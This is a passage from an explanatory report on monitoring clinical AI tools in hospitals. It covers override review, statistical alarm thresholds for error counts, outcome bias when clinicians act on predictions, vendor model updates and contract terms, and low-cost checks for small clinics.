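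Overrides are harder to interpret. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that when clinicians rarely edit drafts, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be reading them. They cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from records, in which human error caused nearly half of the AI's disagreements with staff. An independent reviewer should therefore examine a sample of both the overrides and the cases where clinicians agreed with the system.

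For written output, *A prebill control plane for record integrity* proposes that reviewers mark each statement as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. If they mark 940 statements as supported, 20 as unsupported and 40 as impossible to judge, the unsupported rate is 20/960, or 2.1%, and they report the 40 separately. The paper also recommends that staff do some work without the AI, to check that they can still review its output independently. A language model can help with the marking, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests giving that model its own silent trial.

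User ratings can't replace reading the outputs. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and 73% of their ratings for patient history summaries were positive, even though the summaries contained unsupported claims.

### When should an error count trigger an alarm?

Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen outputs a week, and tests before release put the error rate at 2%, so they should expect an average of four errors a week. If the hospital investigated whenever reviewers found five or more, it would investigate in more than a third of weeks even if the error rate had not changed. If it investigated only when they found ten or more, chance alone would trigger an investigation in 0.7% of weeks, or about once every two and a half years.

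This alarm can be slow to detect a real problem. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, reviewers will find an average of eight errors a week, and the count will reach the alarm threshold of ten in only 28% of weeks. Detection then takes 3.6 weeks on average, with a 7% chance of no alarm in the first eight weeks. If the system produces 5,000 outputs a week, the doubling adds 100 errors a week, or an average of about 360 before the alarm goes off.

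Adding up several weeks of results makes it easier to detect a small, lasting rise in the error rate. Over four weeks, the reviewers check 800 outputs and expect 16 errors. An alarm set at 27 errors would go off by chance in less than 1% of four-week periods, but would detect a doubled error rate about 84% of the time. The weekly alarm would detect the doubling within four weeks only 73% of the time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* discusses several methods, including the CUSUM chart, which updates a running total of excess errors after every batch. The hospital should keep the weekly alarm too, because a jump to a 10% error rate would almost certainly trigger it in the first week.

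Dangerous errors need a separate rule. A tenfold overdose should start an investigation the same day, even if it is the only error that week.

### When outcomes mislead

When clinicians act on a prediction, they may prevent the predicted event. Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of needing intensive care, and 30 would need it without an alert. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 12 of the 30 transfers, so only 18 patients go to intensive care. The 12 prevented transfers look like false alarms, and the score appears to overstate the risk.

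Correcting the score to fit these data would harm patients. The stated risk would fall from 30% to 18%, and if the hospital's alert threshold were 20%, the alerts would stop. Without them, the nurses would no longer prevent the 12 transfers to intensive care.

Poursoltan and colleagues describe ways to separate the effect of the alert from a fault in the model. The best is to randomly assign which patients or wards have the alert. If a hospital has to introduce the alert ward by ward, it can compare wards that have it with those still waiting. It can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below, who are nearly as ill but trigger no alert.

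Acting on a prediction can also make it look right when it was wrong. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a blockage in patients with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. Once surgeons see the model's result, they may operate partly because of it, and each such operation then counts as a correct prediction.

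Monitoring is also harder when outcomes arrive late. If a model predicts death within six months, the hospital cannot fully check January's predictions until July. Partial results are biased because deaths are known at once, but survival is not confirmed until the six months are up. Leaving out patients who are still alive but have not reached six months makes the death rate look too high, and counting them all as survivors makes it look too low.

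*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the outcome of interest. For the six-month model, that might be an emergency admission within 30 days. The hospital can also monitor the input data without waiting for outcomes. In the MRI model, the most informative input was the reason for the appointment. The share of appointments with no reason given fell from about 14% to 5–6% over several years, which a monthly count would have revealed.

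### When the supplier changes the model

A vendor may change the language model a hospital uses from one month to the next, and this can greatly affect performance. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of an assistant made by their company, Canvas Medical, on the same 823 cases. The assistant turns recorded visits into chart entries. The first four versions, which differed in their prompts and design, had median scores of 83% to 84%. Newer underlying models raised the median to 95%. Changing to a less suitable model could lower it by as much.

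Each round of testing cost about $3,600 in computing. The larger expense was the 919 hours that 20 clinicians spent on the scoring criteria, but Canvas can reuse the criteria for every version.

A deployer should ask for four terms in its contract:

- The vendor names the exact model version and keeps it unchanged for a stated period.
- The vendor gives notice, such as 90 days, before changing the model, its instructions or the documents it searches.
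- The deployer can run the old and new versions side by side during that time.
- The deployer can leave without penalty if the new version fails its tests.

Keeping the same model version only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old models. Stanford reruns the tests for each of its automated tasks whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. A hospital with many tools built on one model could also test shared abilities, such as summarising, across all of them, following the approach proposed in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

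The retest should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 25 wrong. The new version may have corrected 20 of the old errors and made 15 new ones. If several of those 15 are missed emergencies, the deployer should reject the update despite the lower total. The deployer also has to recheck the handover threshold, since models differ widely in how often they defer. To detect unannounced changes, the deployer can run the same small set of cases every day.

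If the new version fails, the deployer returns to the old one. If the old version is no longer available, the deployer has to work without AI, so staff should practise this in advance. A ward can go back to the sepsis checks it used before the AI system. A company that switches off a mental-health chatbot has to tell users where else to get help, because some may depend on the chatbot at night.

### Who tests locally, and what a small clinic can do

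More hospitals are testing their predictive tools. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share checking all or most models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, while the share checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. For monitoring after release, Healthcare Dive gives a 2024 figure of 79%, while the adoption study gives 58.1%, probably because it counts only hospitals that monitored most of their models. Hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from one spreadsheet to a full programme. Larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to test locally, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*.

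The survey's questions about testing covered only predictive AI, but hospitals have since adopted language models quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Small, remote hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but after adjustment for other differences they were about as likely to use generative AI. Many of these hospitals therefore use the tools that are hardest to test and have the fewest people to test them.

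A clinic without data staff can still do useful checks. Before buying, it can ask the vendor for results from similar clinics and which version of the tool they apply to. Its clinicians can write 30 cases based on their usual patients, including a few emergencies, and run them through the tool before launch, every month and after each update. The clinic can also name one person to log complaints and errors, and give that person the authority to switch the tool off.

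The clinic should also read some real outputs, but its error counts are unlikely to reveal a gradual decline. If it checks 50 outputs a month and expects a 2% error rate, an alarm set at four errors a month will take about seven months on average to detect a doubling of that rate. Ten clinics that use the same version and pool their reviews would check 500 outputs a month. With an alarm set at 18 errors, they would detect the doubling in about 70% of months, with false alarms in about 1%. A regional health network or a professional association could organise this.

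A clinic that cannot manage even the monthly cases should use the system only for tasks in which a clinician checks every output, such as drafting letters, and should not let a chatbot advise patients unsupervised.
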